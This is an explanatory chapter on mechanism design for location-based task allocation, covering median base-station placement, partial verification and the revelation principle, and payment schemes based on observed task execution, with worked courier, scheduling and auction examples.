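Other signals can rule out some of the remaining lies. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) proposes comparing a device's claimed position with distances measured from nearby radio signals and with readings from its motion sensors. The method needs no extra hardware and can sometimes recover the true position, but it works only where there are enough such signals. The platform must also be able to trust the readings, which is harder when the device belongs to the courier.

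### The median mechanism

The designer can remove the incentive to lie in one kind of location report without checks or payments. In *Mechanism Design for Wireless Powered Spatial Crowdsourcing Networks*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) study workers who collect data in places without reliable power or communications, such as an earthquake zone. The platform sends a mobile base station, such as a drone, to gather the data and recharge the workers' devices wirelessly. Workers report their locations after the platform has settled how much charging power each will receive. But sending data farther uses more power, so every worker wants the station as close as possible.

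Suppose three workers are on a straight road at positions 0, 3 and 12. If they all send data at the same rate and the platform's power use grows with the square of the distance, the platform uses the least power by placing the station at their average position, 5. But the worker at 12 can bring the station to its own position by claiming to be at 33, because the average of 0, 3 and 33 is 12.

The median mechanism puts the station at the middle reported position, which is 3. The worker at 12 can report any position above 3 without moving the station. If it reports a position below 3, the station moves farther away. The worker at 0 cannot pull the station closer either, and the worker at 3 already has it at its own position. On a map, the platform finds the median separately for the east–west and north–south coordinates.

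The mechanism relies on workers having single-peaked preferences. Each worker most wants the station at its own position and likes other positions less the farther they are from it in either direction. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that, for such preferences along a line, a rule that treats all workers alike is truthful exactly when it picks the median of a set made up of the workers' reports and some fixed points chosen in advance.

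The version that Jiao and colleagues use is truthful only when the number of workers is odd. With an even number, it averages the two middle reports, which lets a worker in the middle gain by lying. If two workers are at 0 and 10, the station goes to 5, but the worker at 10 can move it to 10 by claiming to be at 20. The platform could fix this by always choosing the lower of the two middle reports.

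A second version adds a fixed point to the reports, such as the center of the area. Unlike the first, it is truthful only when the number of workers is even. Jiao and colleagues calculate that the added point lowers the platform's average cost for three workers, but three is odd, so workers can manipulate the rule that produces this saving.

### What the median costs

In the road example, the squared distances add up to 78 with the station at the average position and 90 with it at the median. The platform therefore uses about 15% more power, ignoring the station's height. Jiao and colleagues proved that its cost is never more than

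2^(*α*/2) × *N*^(*α*/2 − 1) × *r*_max / *r*_min

times the lowest possible cost. Here *N* is the number of workers, *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest data rates, and *α* measures how quickly the signal fades with distance. If *α* is 2 and the rates are equal, the limit is twice the lowest possible cost. If *α* is 4 and there are 30 workers, it is 120 times.

Typical costs can be much lower. Jiao and colleagues also give a formula for the average cost when *α* is 2 and the workers are scattered evenly at random over a square. For odd numbers of workers with equal data rates, it implies that the median's average cost is (*N* + 3)/(*N* + 2) times the minimum, again ignoring the station's height. That is 20% more with three workers and 3% more with 31. *Task Allocation and Mobile Base Station Deployment in Wireless Powered Spatial Crowdsourcing* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2019)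 had already reported simulations in which the gap shrank as more workers joined and grew as the signal faded faster.

For the 2020 paper, Jiao and colleagues used a month of location records from New York buses, treating 95 vehicles as workers. Adding workers did not reliably bring the median's cost closer to the minimum, because different buses tended to be in different places. They also trained a neural network on past locations to choose the fixed points in Moulin's rule. Compared with the plain median, this reduced the ratio of actual to minimum cost by at least 5.19% on average and 18.39% in the worst case. The simulations measured the cost under honest reports and did not test whether people would report honestly.

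The median mechanism does not help to choose a courier, because couriers all want a paying job wherever they are, and a courier that admits to being far away gets nothing in return. With a base station, workers have a reason to tell the truth, because a worker that lies about its location may cause the station to be put in a worse place for that worker.

### What published auctions assume

Papers on task auctions that use location often prove that agents will report their costs or values truthfully, but assume that their locations are correct. *SPARCAS* (Das, Nath and Saha, 2019) describes an auction for robots that have different owners and share a network of tracks. Before an intersection, each robot announces its current cell, the cell it wants to enter next, and the value of moving now. The auction chooses the combination of moves with the highest total value and always leaves one cell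 of the intersection empty to prevent deadlock. Each robot pays the value that the others lose because of its presence. For example, if two robots want the same cell, the one that announced the higher value moves and pays the value the other announced.

Das and colleagues proved that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy only for the value a robot announces. Their model allows a robot to announce a false value but assumes that the two cells it reports are always correct. This assumption is plausible for robots close enough to sense each other, and a robot that lies about its next cell risks a collision. However, the mechanism divides the money collected at an intersection equally among the robots that are not there, so a robot's location can affect what it receives. The amounts are small. In one set of simulations, about 95% of the robots never paid anything, and with 75 robots the average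 payment was 0.013, compared with an average value of 2.56.

In these simulations, the value of moving also depends on how long the robot has waited. It equals the waiting time plus 1, multiplied by a weight of 0.02, 0.065 or 0.2 for the robot's class. Suppose a robot in the middle class has waited 9 steps, giving a value of 0.65, and a robot in the top class has waited 4 steps, giving a value of 1. The first robot could win by bidding 1.3, as if it had waited 19 steps, but it would then pay 1 for a move worth 0.65. If the platform used the same formula to set priorities without charging for them, the robot could win with the same lie and pay nothing.

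The theorem also assumes that each robot plans only for the current step. A robot that plans further ahead might do better by losing now and paying less to cross later, much as buyer 1 did in the ice-cream auctions.

Mukhopadhyay, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Online Participatory Sensing in Double Auction Environment with Location Information*, design a market for people who collect data with their phones. Agents in the market may lie about their values, and may report arriving later or leaving earlier than they really do. The platform groups workers by location and runs a separate auction for each group. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that workers cannot gain by lying about their location, because the platform tracks it when they deliver the completed task.

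That argument is incomplete, because the platform needs the locations earlier, when it forms the groups. Like the courier who claimed to be in the south, a worker might gain by lying to join a group with fewer cheap rivals, and could then travel to that area before delivering the data. To deter the lie, the platform would need to know where the worker was at the time of the report, or make the worker's payment depend on an outcome that the lie makes worse.

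*TRUST-SC*, whose proof covers only prices, has the same gap, because it takes as known the locations that it uses to group workers.

| Mechanism | What agents may misreport | How it treats location |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues' median | Location | Private; the rule removes the gain from lying if the number of workers is odd |
| SPARCAS | Value of moving | Always correct |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' market | Value, arrival and departure | Tracked when the worker delivers |
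| *TRUST-SC* | Price | Known |

The word "private" can be misleading in this literature. *Location Privacy in Spatial Crowdsourcing* (To and Shahabi, 2017) surveys ways to keep workers' locations confidential when a server assigns them nearby tasks. It addresses the risk that the server or a customer could track a worker, not the risk that a worker might lie. Confidentiality can conflict with verification, because a server that receives only a blurred location has less evidence for checking a worker's claim. The survey also describes an arrangement in which the server publishes the tasks and workers choose for themselves. Workers then don't have to report a location to get a task, but some tasks may attract several workers and others none.

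### Evidence of false reports

Some drivers falsify their locations. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes ride-hailing drivers who report false positions and invent rides to collect bonuses. Some also take unnecessarily long routes to raise the fare, or falsify the record of their route. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* cites 2016 and 2025 press coverage of ride-hailing fraud in China. Good measurements of how often drivers or couriers do this are hard to find. A platform's count of caught drivers would understate the problem if many lies were small enough to pass its checks.

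Researchers have measured the effects of false reports more directly in traffic control. Some traffic signals divide green time among the approaches to an intersection based on the positions and speeds that vehicles broadcast. No one bids, but the signals still allocate something valuable based on these reports.

Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, tested such a system, called I-SIG. They assumed that the attacker could observe the vehicles' broadcasts and the signals but did not know how the controller made its decisions. They found that false data could cause excessive delay at the intersection. Valid digital certificates did not help, because they identify the sender without showing that the message is true. Separate safety equipment still prevented conflicting green lights and enforced the minimum and maximum green times. The attacker in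 this study wanted to disrupt the signals as much as possible, so a driver who only wanted a quicker green light might do less damage.

Checks can also make things worse. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks* (2017) compared several ways of filtering out false vehicles before they affected the signals. The simulations added false vehicles at rates of 0.02 and 0.08 per second to different levels of real traffic. One method reduced the average delay in every setting. Another usually helped, but with a traffic flow of 0.14 and the lower rate of false vehicles, it caused more delay than having no filter, probably because it also discarded genuine reports, which would do the most harm when few reports were false.

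## Checks that exclude some lies and not others

A check on presence stops an agent from claiming to have arrived earlier than it did, but not later. A position reading accurate to within a kilometer exposes a lie of five kilometers but not one of 500 meters. Economists call this partial verification. Under some checks of this kind, the designer's best rule leads agents to misreport.

### Which types can pass as which

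Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, gave the standard model. An agent's true type determines which false types it can report, and it can always report truthfully. We can draw the model as a graph with a dot for each type and an arrow from *u* to *v* if an agent of type *u* can pass as type *v*. Without verification, every type has an arrow to every other type, and perfect verification removes all the arrows.

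If agents can report arriving later than they did but not earlier, arrows run from each arrival time to every later time. An agent that arrived at 2:00 can claim 2:10, and an agent that arrived at 2:10 can claim 2:20. The agent that arrived at 2:00 can also claim 2:20 directly.

If a check tolerates position errors of up to 1 km, a courier 3 km from the pickup can pass as one 2 km away, and a courier 2 km away can pass as one 1 km away. But the courier at 3 km cannot pass as one at 1 km, because the two permitted errors add up to 2 km, which exceeds the tolerance.

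Green and Laffont's nested range condition requires that if *u* can pass as *v* and *v* can pass as *w*, then *u* can pass as *w*. Late arrival satisfies this condition, but the 1 km tolerance does not.

| Check | What an agent can still claim | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | Yes |
| Presence throughout the reported window | Any window inside the true one | Yes |
| Which district the courier is in | Any position in that district | Yes |
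| Position, with a tolerance of 1 km | Any position within 1 km of the true one | No |

The district check may be much cruder than the 1 km check, but it satisfies the condition because everyone in a district has the same misreport set. The reachability check also satisfies it just after a confirmed delivery, when a courier can claim any point within a fixed circle. The condition fails when the set of possible claims moves with the agent's true position.

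### Why the revelation principle needs the condition

Under the revelation principle, the designer lies on the agent's behalf. Suppose that under some rule, type *v* does best by reporting *w*. The designer writes a new rule that gives anyone who reports *v* the outcome that reporting *w* used to bring, so *v* can get it honestly. But any other type *u* that can pass as *v* can now get that outcome too. This gives *u* a new option only if the check had stopped it from reporting *w* under the old rule.

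*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) uses this idea in a short proof about accept-or-reject decisions. The proof replaces the old rule with a new one that gives each type the best result that any of its possible reports would have earned under the old rule. If the nested range condition holds, no type can do better by lying under the new rule.

In *Mechanism Design*, Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012) adapt a three-type example from Green and Laffont to show what happens without the condition. In courier terms, suppose a courier applies for a place on a shift and values that place at 1. The courier may be far away, at a middling distance or near. A far courier can pass as middling and a middling one can pass as near, but no other lie is possible. The platform wants to accept middling and near couriers and turn far ones away.

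| True position | Possible reports | Truthful rule | Rule that accepts only "near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Far, middling | No place, but a payment of 1 | No place |
| Middling | Middling, near | Place | Claims to be near and gets a place |
| Near | Near | Place | Place |

If honest middling couriers get a place, a far courier will claim to be middling unless the platform pays it 1 to admit that it is far. If the platform accepts only couriers that claim to be near, it gets the result it wants without paying anything, but a middling courier then has to lie to get a place.

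The same thing happens in the pickup auction from the first section, where A, B and C were 8, 4 and 12 minutes away. Suppose a check tolerates errors of up to 2 minutes. The winner is paid more for a shorter reported delay, so each courier reports a delay 2 minutes shorter than the true one. Every score rises by 2, to 8, 10 and 5. B still wins and the platform pays 18 − 8 = 10, the same as if everyone were honest. But if B alone told the truth, its score would be 8 and it would tie with A.

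The platform cannot restore honest reporting by subtracting the 2 minutes itself. A could still report 6 minutes, and the platform would then treat A as 4 minutes away.

### The cost of allowing misreports

A rule that relies on misreports puts honest couriers at a disadvantage, and the platform has to know how large a lie its check will miss. The best rule can also be hard to find. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the cheapest payments that make a given rule truthful. If the designer also considers rules that rely on misreports, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This holds even if no type has more than two possible lies and no chain of lies leads back to its start. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that finding the best mechanism when the revelation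 principle fails is also NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and agents who all have the same preferences.

Caragiannis and colleagues give a fast method for a simple case, in which types are arranged in a line and each can pass itself off only as the next one.

With payments, the nested range condition is still sufficient for the revelation principle, because the designer can copy *w*'s payment along with its outcome, but it is no longer necessary. It fails for the three courier types, yet suitable payments can make any rule truthful there. Yu (2011), in *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle*, corrected a mistake in a published version of the exact condition with payments. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011), who had proposed that version, accepted the correction in a published response. The correct condition, called strong decomposability, is slightly weaker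 than theirs.

*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) recovers the revelation principle without the nested range condition by separating what agents say from what they have to prove. In the shift example, the courier first says where it is, and the platform then tells it which check to pass. A courier that says it is middling has to pass the check for "near". A far courier can also say it is middling, but it will fail that check. The middling courier has told the truth, but it still has to submit a false reading when the platform asks for one. This works if the platform can turn away anyone who doesn't produce the evidence it asks for.

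### Heartbeat messages

The revelation principle can fail even when the nested range condition holds, if the graph leaves out something that agents could prove. Parkes gives an example with one agent, who values an item at 1 and can stay for either one period or two. An agent of either type can claim to be the other, so the condition holds. The auctioneer uses the following procedure:

1. In period 1, the agent either asks for the item or declines.
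2. If it asks, it gets the item immediately and pays 3.
3. If it is still there in period 2, it can send a message and get 2.01 back.

An agent that can stay pays 0.99 in total and gains 0.01. An agent that has to leave would pay 3 for something worth 1, so it declines. A mechanism that takes a single report in period 1 cannot reproduce this result, because it would have to give the patient agent the item for 0.99, and an impatient agent would then claim to be patient.

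Parkes's remedy is to add heartbeat messages. The agent still reports its type only once, but it must also send an empty message in every period of the window it reported. An agent that has left cannot do this, so the auctioneer finds out if it claimed it would stay longer than it did.

In the example, the auctioneer finds out only after handing over the item. The heartbeat works because the auctioneer already holds the agent's money, and the agent loses its refund if it leaves early. The heartbeat must also be a signal that only a present agent can send. A courier's phone could keep sending automatic messages after the courier has gone home, so a platform might ask the courier to scan a code at the depot instead.

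### Why distance-based checks add so little

A distance-based check catches large lies and misses small ones. It can be useful if the designer is willing to rely on misreports, as in the pickup auction. But if the designer wants agents to report truthfully, it is often no better than no check.

For example, suppose couriers differ only in position, all want the job equally, and face a check that tolerates errors of 100 meters. A courier at 3 km can pass as one at 2.9 km, so under a truthful rule it must do at least as well as that courier. The courier at 2.9 km can also pass as the one at 3 km, so the two must do equally well. The same reasoning applies at each 100-meter step along the road, so couriers at every distance must do equally well, just as they would have to without the check. The platform could still give the job to the nearest courier, but only by paying the distant ones as much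 for losing as the winner gains.

When agents differ in their preferences, the general result depends on the set of possible types being convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible sets of values is also possible. Caragiannis and colleagues show that for such types, catching every lie larger than some fixed size, however small, does not make any additional rule truthful. The result follows from a theorem by Archer and Kleinberg.

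Costs provide a simple case. Suppose a check catches any courier that misstates its cost by more than 0.1. Write *G*(*c*) for the expected gain of an honest courier with cost *c*, and *q*(*c*) for its chance of winning. A courier with a cost of 6 that claims 6.1 gets what the 6.1 courier gets, and saves 0.1 whenever it wins. If small lies don't pay, then

*G*(6) ≥ *G*(6.1) + 0.1 *q*(6.1)

and

*G*(6.1) ≥ *G*(6.2) + 0.1 *q*(6.2).

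Together these give *G*(6) ≥ *G*(6.2) + 0.1 *q*(6.1) + 0.1 *q*(6.2). If the courier with a cost of 6 could claim 6.2, it would get *G*(6.2) + 0.2 *q*(6.2). So it gains nothing from the bigger lie either, as long as *q*(6.1) is at least *q*(6.2). This must be true, because otherwise either the 6.1 courier would gain by claiming 6.2, or the 6.2 courier would gain by claiming 6.1. Any rule that prevents the small lies therefore also prevents the bigger lie that the check was there to block.

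The last step uses lies in both directions, so the argument does not apply to one-sided checks. It also requires intermediate types. If couriers can only be at depots 5 km apart, a check with a tolerance of 1 km catches every lie. Archer and Kleinberg note in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces* that the result can fail for non-convex sets of types, even when the set is two-dimensional and has no holes.

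### Voting and base stations

Distance-based checks don't help with voting either. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if an election has at least three candidates, any of whom can win, and no voter can ever gain by lying, then one voter must be a dictator, whose favorite always wins. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this holds even if the only lie a voter can tell is to swap two neighboring candidates in its ranking.

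Their proof turns any false ranking into a series of such swaps:

1. A voter can get from its true ranking to any other by swapping neighbors, without ever swapping the same pair twice.
2. If a swap changes the winner, it must be a swap of the old winner and the new one. Otherwise both rankings would put those two candidates in the same order, and a voter with one of the rankings would gain by reporting the other.
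3. The ranking before the swap must put the old winner above the new one, or a voter with that ranking would gain from the swap.
4. That pair is never swapped again, so the voter's true ranking also puts the old winner higher.

Each change of winner therefore leaves the voter worse off by their true ranking. If no single swap benefits the voter, no false ranking does either, and the original theorem applies.

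Fotakis and Zampetakis (2013), in *Truthfulness Flooded Domains and the Power of Verification for Mechanism Design*, explain why this happens in so many settings. They study symmetric checks, under which *u* can pass as *v* whenever *v* can pass as *u*. Without payments, such a check adds nothing if any two types are connected by a finite chain of permitted lies along which preferences are consistent. This means that if the first type prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b*, and the last type likes *a* at least as much as *b*, every type in between must also prefer *a* to *b*. With infinitely many types, this must also hold for every shorter chain from the same start. With payments, the types in between must also prefer *a* to *b* by an amount between those of the first and last types.

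This sufficient condition is not quite necessary. Fotakis and Zampetakis also give an exact condition for the case without payments, but it is harder to use because the designer has to consider every rule that would be truthful with the check.

These results cover placing a base station on a road. For a single station, a check with a fixed tolerance does not make any rule truthful that wasn't already truthful without the check. In the earlier example with workers at 0, 3 and 12, if the check lets the worker at 12 claim to be at 13, that worker can still move the station from the average position, 5, to 5.33.

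With two stations, a distance-based check can help. Suppose a worker wants to be as close as possible to a station, and the platform will put either both stations at 5, or one at 0 and one at 10. The worker prefers separate stations if it is below 2.5 or above 7.5, and both at 5 if it is in between. The platform separates the stations only if the worker reports a position above 7.5, so without a check, a worker at 0 would claim to be at 10. A check that catches errors of more than 4 prevents a worker below 2.5 from claiming a position above 7.5. A worker between 3.5 and 7.5 can still make that claim, but has no reason to because it prefers both stations at 5. The general argument does not apply here because the chain of small lies from 0 to 10 passes through workers who prefer a different placement from those at both ends.

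### One-sided checks

A one-sided check blocks lies in one direction and allows them in the other. In Caragiannis and colleagues' example, a machine that bids for computing jobs can understate but not overstate its speed. Such checks have led to strong positive results in scheduling and in auctions of several items at once.

"Nearest first" shows why checks that exclude only some lies are useful. Couriers can gain from lying only by claiming to be nearer than they are, so a check that blocks all such claims leaves only lies that no courier wants to tell.

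Fotakis and Zampetakis call a check asymmetric if it allows exactly one of any two types to pass as the other and no chain of possible lies leads back to its start. They prove that some asymmetric check can make a rule truthful without payments if and only if the rule has no cycle of profitable lies. In the simplest cycle, *u* prefers what *v* gets and *v* prefers what *u* gets. Few sensible rules have such a cycle, because the designer could make both happier by swapping their outcomes. If payments are also possible, an asymmetric check can make any rule truthful, because payments can fail only when there is a cycle of possible lies whose gains add up to more than zero, and asymmetric checks allow no cycles of lies.

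A check can also replace payments. Fotakis and Zampetakis show that if some set of payments makes a rule truthful, the designer can drop them as long as a check blocks every lie that would have reduced what the agent received or increased what it paid. For example, in a second-price sale of one item, a losing buyer could win by overstating its value, but it would then have to pay. If a check prevents overstatement, the seller can give the item to the highest bidder for free and buyers will still bid honestly. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) finds that how much a designer must check depends on the kind of rule. Rules that don't involve chance usually leave more lies harmless than rules that are truthful only on average over random draws.

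Which direction of lie a check should exclude depends on the platform's rule for choosing an outcome. Suppose a platform puts a base station midway between the two outermost workers to minimize the longest distance from any worker to the station. With workers at 0, 3 and 12, the station goes to 6, but the worker at 12 can move it to 12 by claiming to be at 24. In Fotakis and Zampetakis's solution, the check stops each worker from claiming to be farther from the midpoint of the others than it really is. The midpoint of the workers at 0 and 3 is 1.5, so the worker at 12 cannot claim to be beyond 12.

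These theorems show which checks would be enough, but the designer may not have them. The check for "nearest first" has to catch a courier that understates its distance by 10 meters as reliably as one that understates it by 10 km. If it tolerates small lies in the profitable direction, a far courier can again pass as one at a middling distance. Sharp one-sided limits usually come from what agents can physically do. A machine can run below its top speed but not above it, and a courier can take longer than necessary to reach a pickup but cannot get there faster than its vehicle allows.

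### How realistic the condition is

Economists disagree about how often the nested range condition holds. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, restated it in economic terms and concluded that it "may be too restrictive". They therefore studied rules that may rely on misreports, and found that partial verification can allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller where it would otherwise be impossible. Strausz agrees that Singh and Wittman give natural examples in which the condition fails, but thinks it arises naturally in many practical settings.

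Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, defend the condition by asking why some lies are impossible. In one of their examples, someone who has found a rare coin can show it or hide it, but someone who has not found it cannot show it. More generally, suppose agents hold documents and can present any combination of them. One agent can then pass as another if it holds all the other's documents. A courier with receipts from the depot and the station can pass as one with only the depot receipt, but a courier with only the depot receipt cannot pass as one with both. If *u* has all of *v*'s documents and *v* has all of *w*'s, then *u* has all of *w*'s, so the condition holds. Bull and Watson argue that real evidence commonly works like this.

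Their argument can fail if agents cannot show everything they have. Suppose a platform accepts only one photograph from each courier. Courier X has a photo of the depot, Z has a photo of the station, and Y has both. If the platform wants to reward X and Y but not Z, Y has to send the depot photo. If it wants to reward Y and Z but not X, Y has to send the station photo. So Y cannot use the same photo to identify itself in both cases. If the platform accepted two photos, Y could prove who it was by sending both.

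Bull and Watson show that when agents can't present all their evidence, some results are possible only if agents make their claims before anyone chooses which evidence to present. In their general procedure, agents send private claims, receive private replies and then present their evidence. In Strausz's solution to the shift problem, the courier also makes its claim before it learns what it must prove.

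Both sides of the disagreement can be right about couriers. Receipts, signatures and check-ins fit Bull and Watson's argument because a courier can withhold them but not easily invent them. A position check with a fixed tolerance does not fit it, because a courier 2 km away can submit a reading of 1 km or 3 km, but not both.

Bull and Watson also assume that presenting evidence costs nothing, and in the basic graph every lie is either free or impossible. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) extends the conditions for the revelation principle to reports that are possible but costly. For example, a courier might be able to fake a receipt by paying a forger.

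## Paying by what is observed when the task is done

The platform can wait until the pickup is over and pay according to the delay it observed. It then doesn't need to prove that a late courier lied about its position, which the late arrival alone wouldn't show. In the pickup auction, courier A could win by claiming to be at the pickup point already, and the platform then paid it 20 − 8 = 12. If the platform also subtracts A's real delay of 8 minutes, A receives 4 for a job that costs it 6, so A loses 2 by lying.

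The platform still uses the reports to choose the winner. Only the payment changes, from 20 − *r* − *s* to 20 − *d* − *s*, where *r* is the reported delay, *d* the real one and *s* the best losing score. The winner's gain is 20 − *d* − *c* − *s*, where *c* is its cost. This gain doesn't depend on its ask or reported position, so a courier does best by winning exactly when its honest score exceeds *s*. Honest reports achieve this, so honesty about both position and cost is a dominant strategy, even if the other couriers lie. The winner also gains nothing by dawdling, because each extra minute takes 1 off the payment.

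This rule puts all the risk of delay on the courier. A pickup with delay *d* is worth 20 − *d* to the platform, which always keeps *s* after paying the courier. If an honest courier B meets traffic and takes 9 minutes instead of 4, it is paid 5 instead of 10, which is 3 less than its cost, while the platform still keeps 6.

The method works only for facts that affect the task's outcome. A courier's position affects its arrival time, but the courier's idle time does not.

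### The compensation-and-bonus mechanism

Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, developed payment after execution for a harder problem. Several agents have to share a set of tasks, and each agent knows how long it would take to do each task. The designer wants to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last agent finishes. A separate second-price auction for each task would assign it to the fastest agent, so one agent might end up with all the work.

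Their mechanism has four steps:

1. Each agent declares how long it would need for each task.
2. The mechanism chooses the allocation that has the shortest makespan according to these declarations.
3. The agents do their tasks, and the mechanism observes how long each task takes. An agent can work more slowly than its best speed but not faster.
4. Each agent receives a compensation and a bonus.

The compensation equals the time the agent spent. The bonus is the negative of the makespan, calculated from the agent's actual times and the other agents' declared times.

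An agent's cost is the time it spends, which the compensation cancels, so its gain equals its bonus. Whatever tasks it has, it gets the highest bonus by working at full speed. The bonus is then the negative of the makespan, calculated from the agent's true times and the others' declared times. If the agent declares its times honestly, the mechanism chooses the allocation that minimizes this makespan. A lie can only change the allocation, which cannot make the agent better off. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so declaring honestly and working at full speed is a dominant strategy.

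Nisan and Ronen illustrate this with two agents and three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Agent 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best plan gives tasks 1 and 3 to agent 1, which needs 55 for both, and task 2 to agent 2, which needs 60, so the makespan is 60. Agent 1 might try to get rid of task 3, gain task 2, or work slowly.

| What agent 1 does | Tasks it gets | Its bonus |
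|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth and works at full speed | 1 and 3 | −60 |
| Claims that task 3 would take it 200 | 1 and 2 | −100 |
| Claims that task 2 would take it 4 | All three | −85 |
| Tells the truth but takes 100 instead of 55 | 1 and 3 | −100 |

When agent 1 claims a time of 200, task 3 goes to agent 2, which needs 100 for it. When agent 1 claims a time of 4, the mechanism calculates that agent 1 will finish all three tasks in 59, but the agent actually needs 85.

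A negative bonus violates the participation constraint. To fix this, Nisan and Ronen add to each agent's bonus the makespan the other agents could achieve on their own. Agent 2 alone would need 260, so agent 1's bonus becomes 260 − 60 = 200. Agent 1 alone would need 85, so agent 2's bonus becomes 85 − 60 = 25. An agent cannot influence the amount added to its own bonus, so its incentives stay the same.

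The designer can also make the bonuses as small as it likes, because the argument holds for any strictly increasing function of the bonus. But smaller bonuses also reduce what an agent loses by lying. If the designer divides the bonuses by 100, agent 1 receives 2 instead of 200, and working slowly costs it 0.4 instead of 40. An agent with even a minor outside reason to work slowly might then do so.

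### How much the observation is worth

When payments depend on observed times, the mechanism always reaches the shortest possible makespan. Without observed times, a mechanism can give each task to the agent that reports the shortest time and pay it the second-shortest reported time. This mechanism is truthful, and its makespan is at most *n* times the shortest possible, where *n* is the number of agents. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism could guarantee anything better. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proves them right.

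*Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) proves that no randomized truthful mechanism can guarantee less than (*n* + 1)/2 times the shortest makespan, even if honesty has to be best only on average over the mechanism's random choices. With ten agents, the best possible guarantee is 10 times the optimum for a deterministic mechanism and at least 5.5 times for a randomized one. A designer who can see how long the work took can guarantee exactly the optimum.

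### Where the mechanism breaks down

The proof of truthfulness needs the allocation to be the best one, and finding it is NP-hard. Practical schedulers use faster algorithms that only come close. Nisan and Ronen proved that the mechanism stops being truthful if the designer substitutes such an algorithm:

1. Suppose that for some set of true times, the algorithm chooses an allocation with a longer makespan than the best one.
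2. Agent 1 could declare an enormous time for every task that the best allocation gives to someone else. If the mechanism is truthful, this cannot shorten the makespan, or agent 1 would gain by doing it.
3. The same is true when each of the other agents makes the same change in turn.
4. Every allocation except the best one now gives some agent a task with an enormous declared time. An algorithm that guarantees to come close must therefore choose the best allocation. But that shortens the makespan, which contradicts the previous steps.

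An agent can safely tell the lies in this proof because it never has to perform the tasks it avoids. When the number of agents is fixed and the times have known limits, Nisan and Ronen use rounding to get as close to the optimum as the designer wants. Their mechanism finds the best allocation for the rounded times and calculates the bonus from them, but compensates agents for the exact time they spent.

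More algorithms qualify if each agent's type is a single number, its speed. Ferrante, Parlato and colleagues (2009), in *Fast payment schemes for truthful mechanisms with verification*, point out that the designer can catch an agent that overstates its speed if the agent gets some work. An agent that understates its speed can avoid detection by delaying its results to match its claim. Earlier research had shown that the algorithm must then meet one condition: an agent that gets no work at some declared speed must also get none if it declares a lower one.

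To see why, suppose a slow agent would get work and a fast agent none. The fast agent could pass as the slow one by delaying, and the slow agent could pass as the fast one because nobody would see it work. A payment that made the slow agent willing to work would be more than enough for the fast agent, which can do the same work at a lower cost. For any algorithm that meets the condition, Ferrante and colleagues give payments that the designer can calculate quickly, as long as there is a limit to how slow agents can be. The result is as close to the optimum as the algorithm's own, or almost as close if speeds can vary continuously. Without observation, the algorithm must meet the stricter condition that declaring a higher speed never reduces an agent's work.

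An agent can also increase its compensation by delaying. Nisan and Ronen rule this out by assuming that an agent is busy for all the time the mechanism observes. Suppose instead that agent 1 finishes in 55, hands over its results at 60 and does something else in between. The makespan is still 60, so its bonus does not change, but it collects 5 for time it did not spend on the tasks. *Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations* (2017) studies a different kind of control, in which the designer makes an agent that overstated its time stay at work for as long as it claimed, so the agent saves no time by pretending to be slow.

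Agents can also help each other. If agent 2 declares 55 for task 2 instead of 60, the allocation stays the same, and so does agent 2's bonus, which depends on its actual time. But agent 1's bonus rises from −60 to −55, and the two could split the extra 5. According to *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case* (2022), Penna and Ventre later constructed mechanisms with verification that resist collusion and still find optimal schedules.

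### Agents that may fail

In the film company example, contractors report how likely they are to finish a rendering job worth 300. The company cannot observe this probability, only whether the contractor finishes. Paying only for finished work does not keep the reports honest, because the contractor must also lose something if it fails. If the company offered 250 on completion and nothing otherwise, the contractor with a 50% chance of finishing and a cost of 100 would expect to receive 125, more than its cost, so it would claim to be certain of finishing.

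Porter, Ronen and colleagues solve this in *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (2008) with a version of the second-score rule. Each agent reports its cost and its chance of success, and the task goes to the agent with the highest expected value minus cost. If the winner succeeds, it receives the full value of the task minus the best losing score. If it fails, it pays the best losing score. The contractor that has a 50% chance of success but claims to be certain then receives 180 if it finishes and pays 120 if it doesn't. Ramchurn and colleagues calculate that it receives 30 on average for work that costs it 100, so it expects to lose 70.

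In effect, the winner buys the project for the best losing score and keeps whatever the result is worth. The requester receives that score whether or not the task succeeds, as the platform did with late pickups. Porter and colleagues proved that honesty is a dominant strategy, that an honest agent can expect not to lose, and that the task goes to the agent with the highest expected total benefit. An agent doesn't benefit from failing deliberately either, because if it makes no effort, it saves its cost but still owes the best losing score.

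An honest agent can still lose a lot through bad luck. In one of Porter and colleagues' examples, a task is worth 210, the winner has a cost of 60 and a 90% chance of success, and the best losing score is 110. The winner receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. After its cost, it gains 19 on average but loses 170 one time in ten. The requester could add a fixed amount to cover such losses, but the payments would then be unacceptably high.

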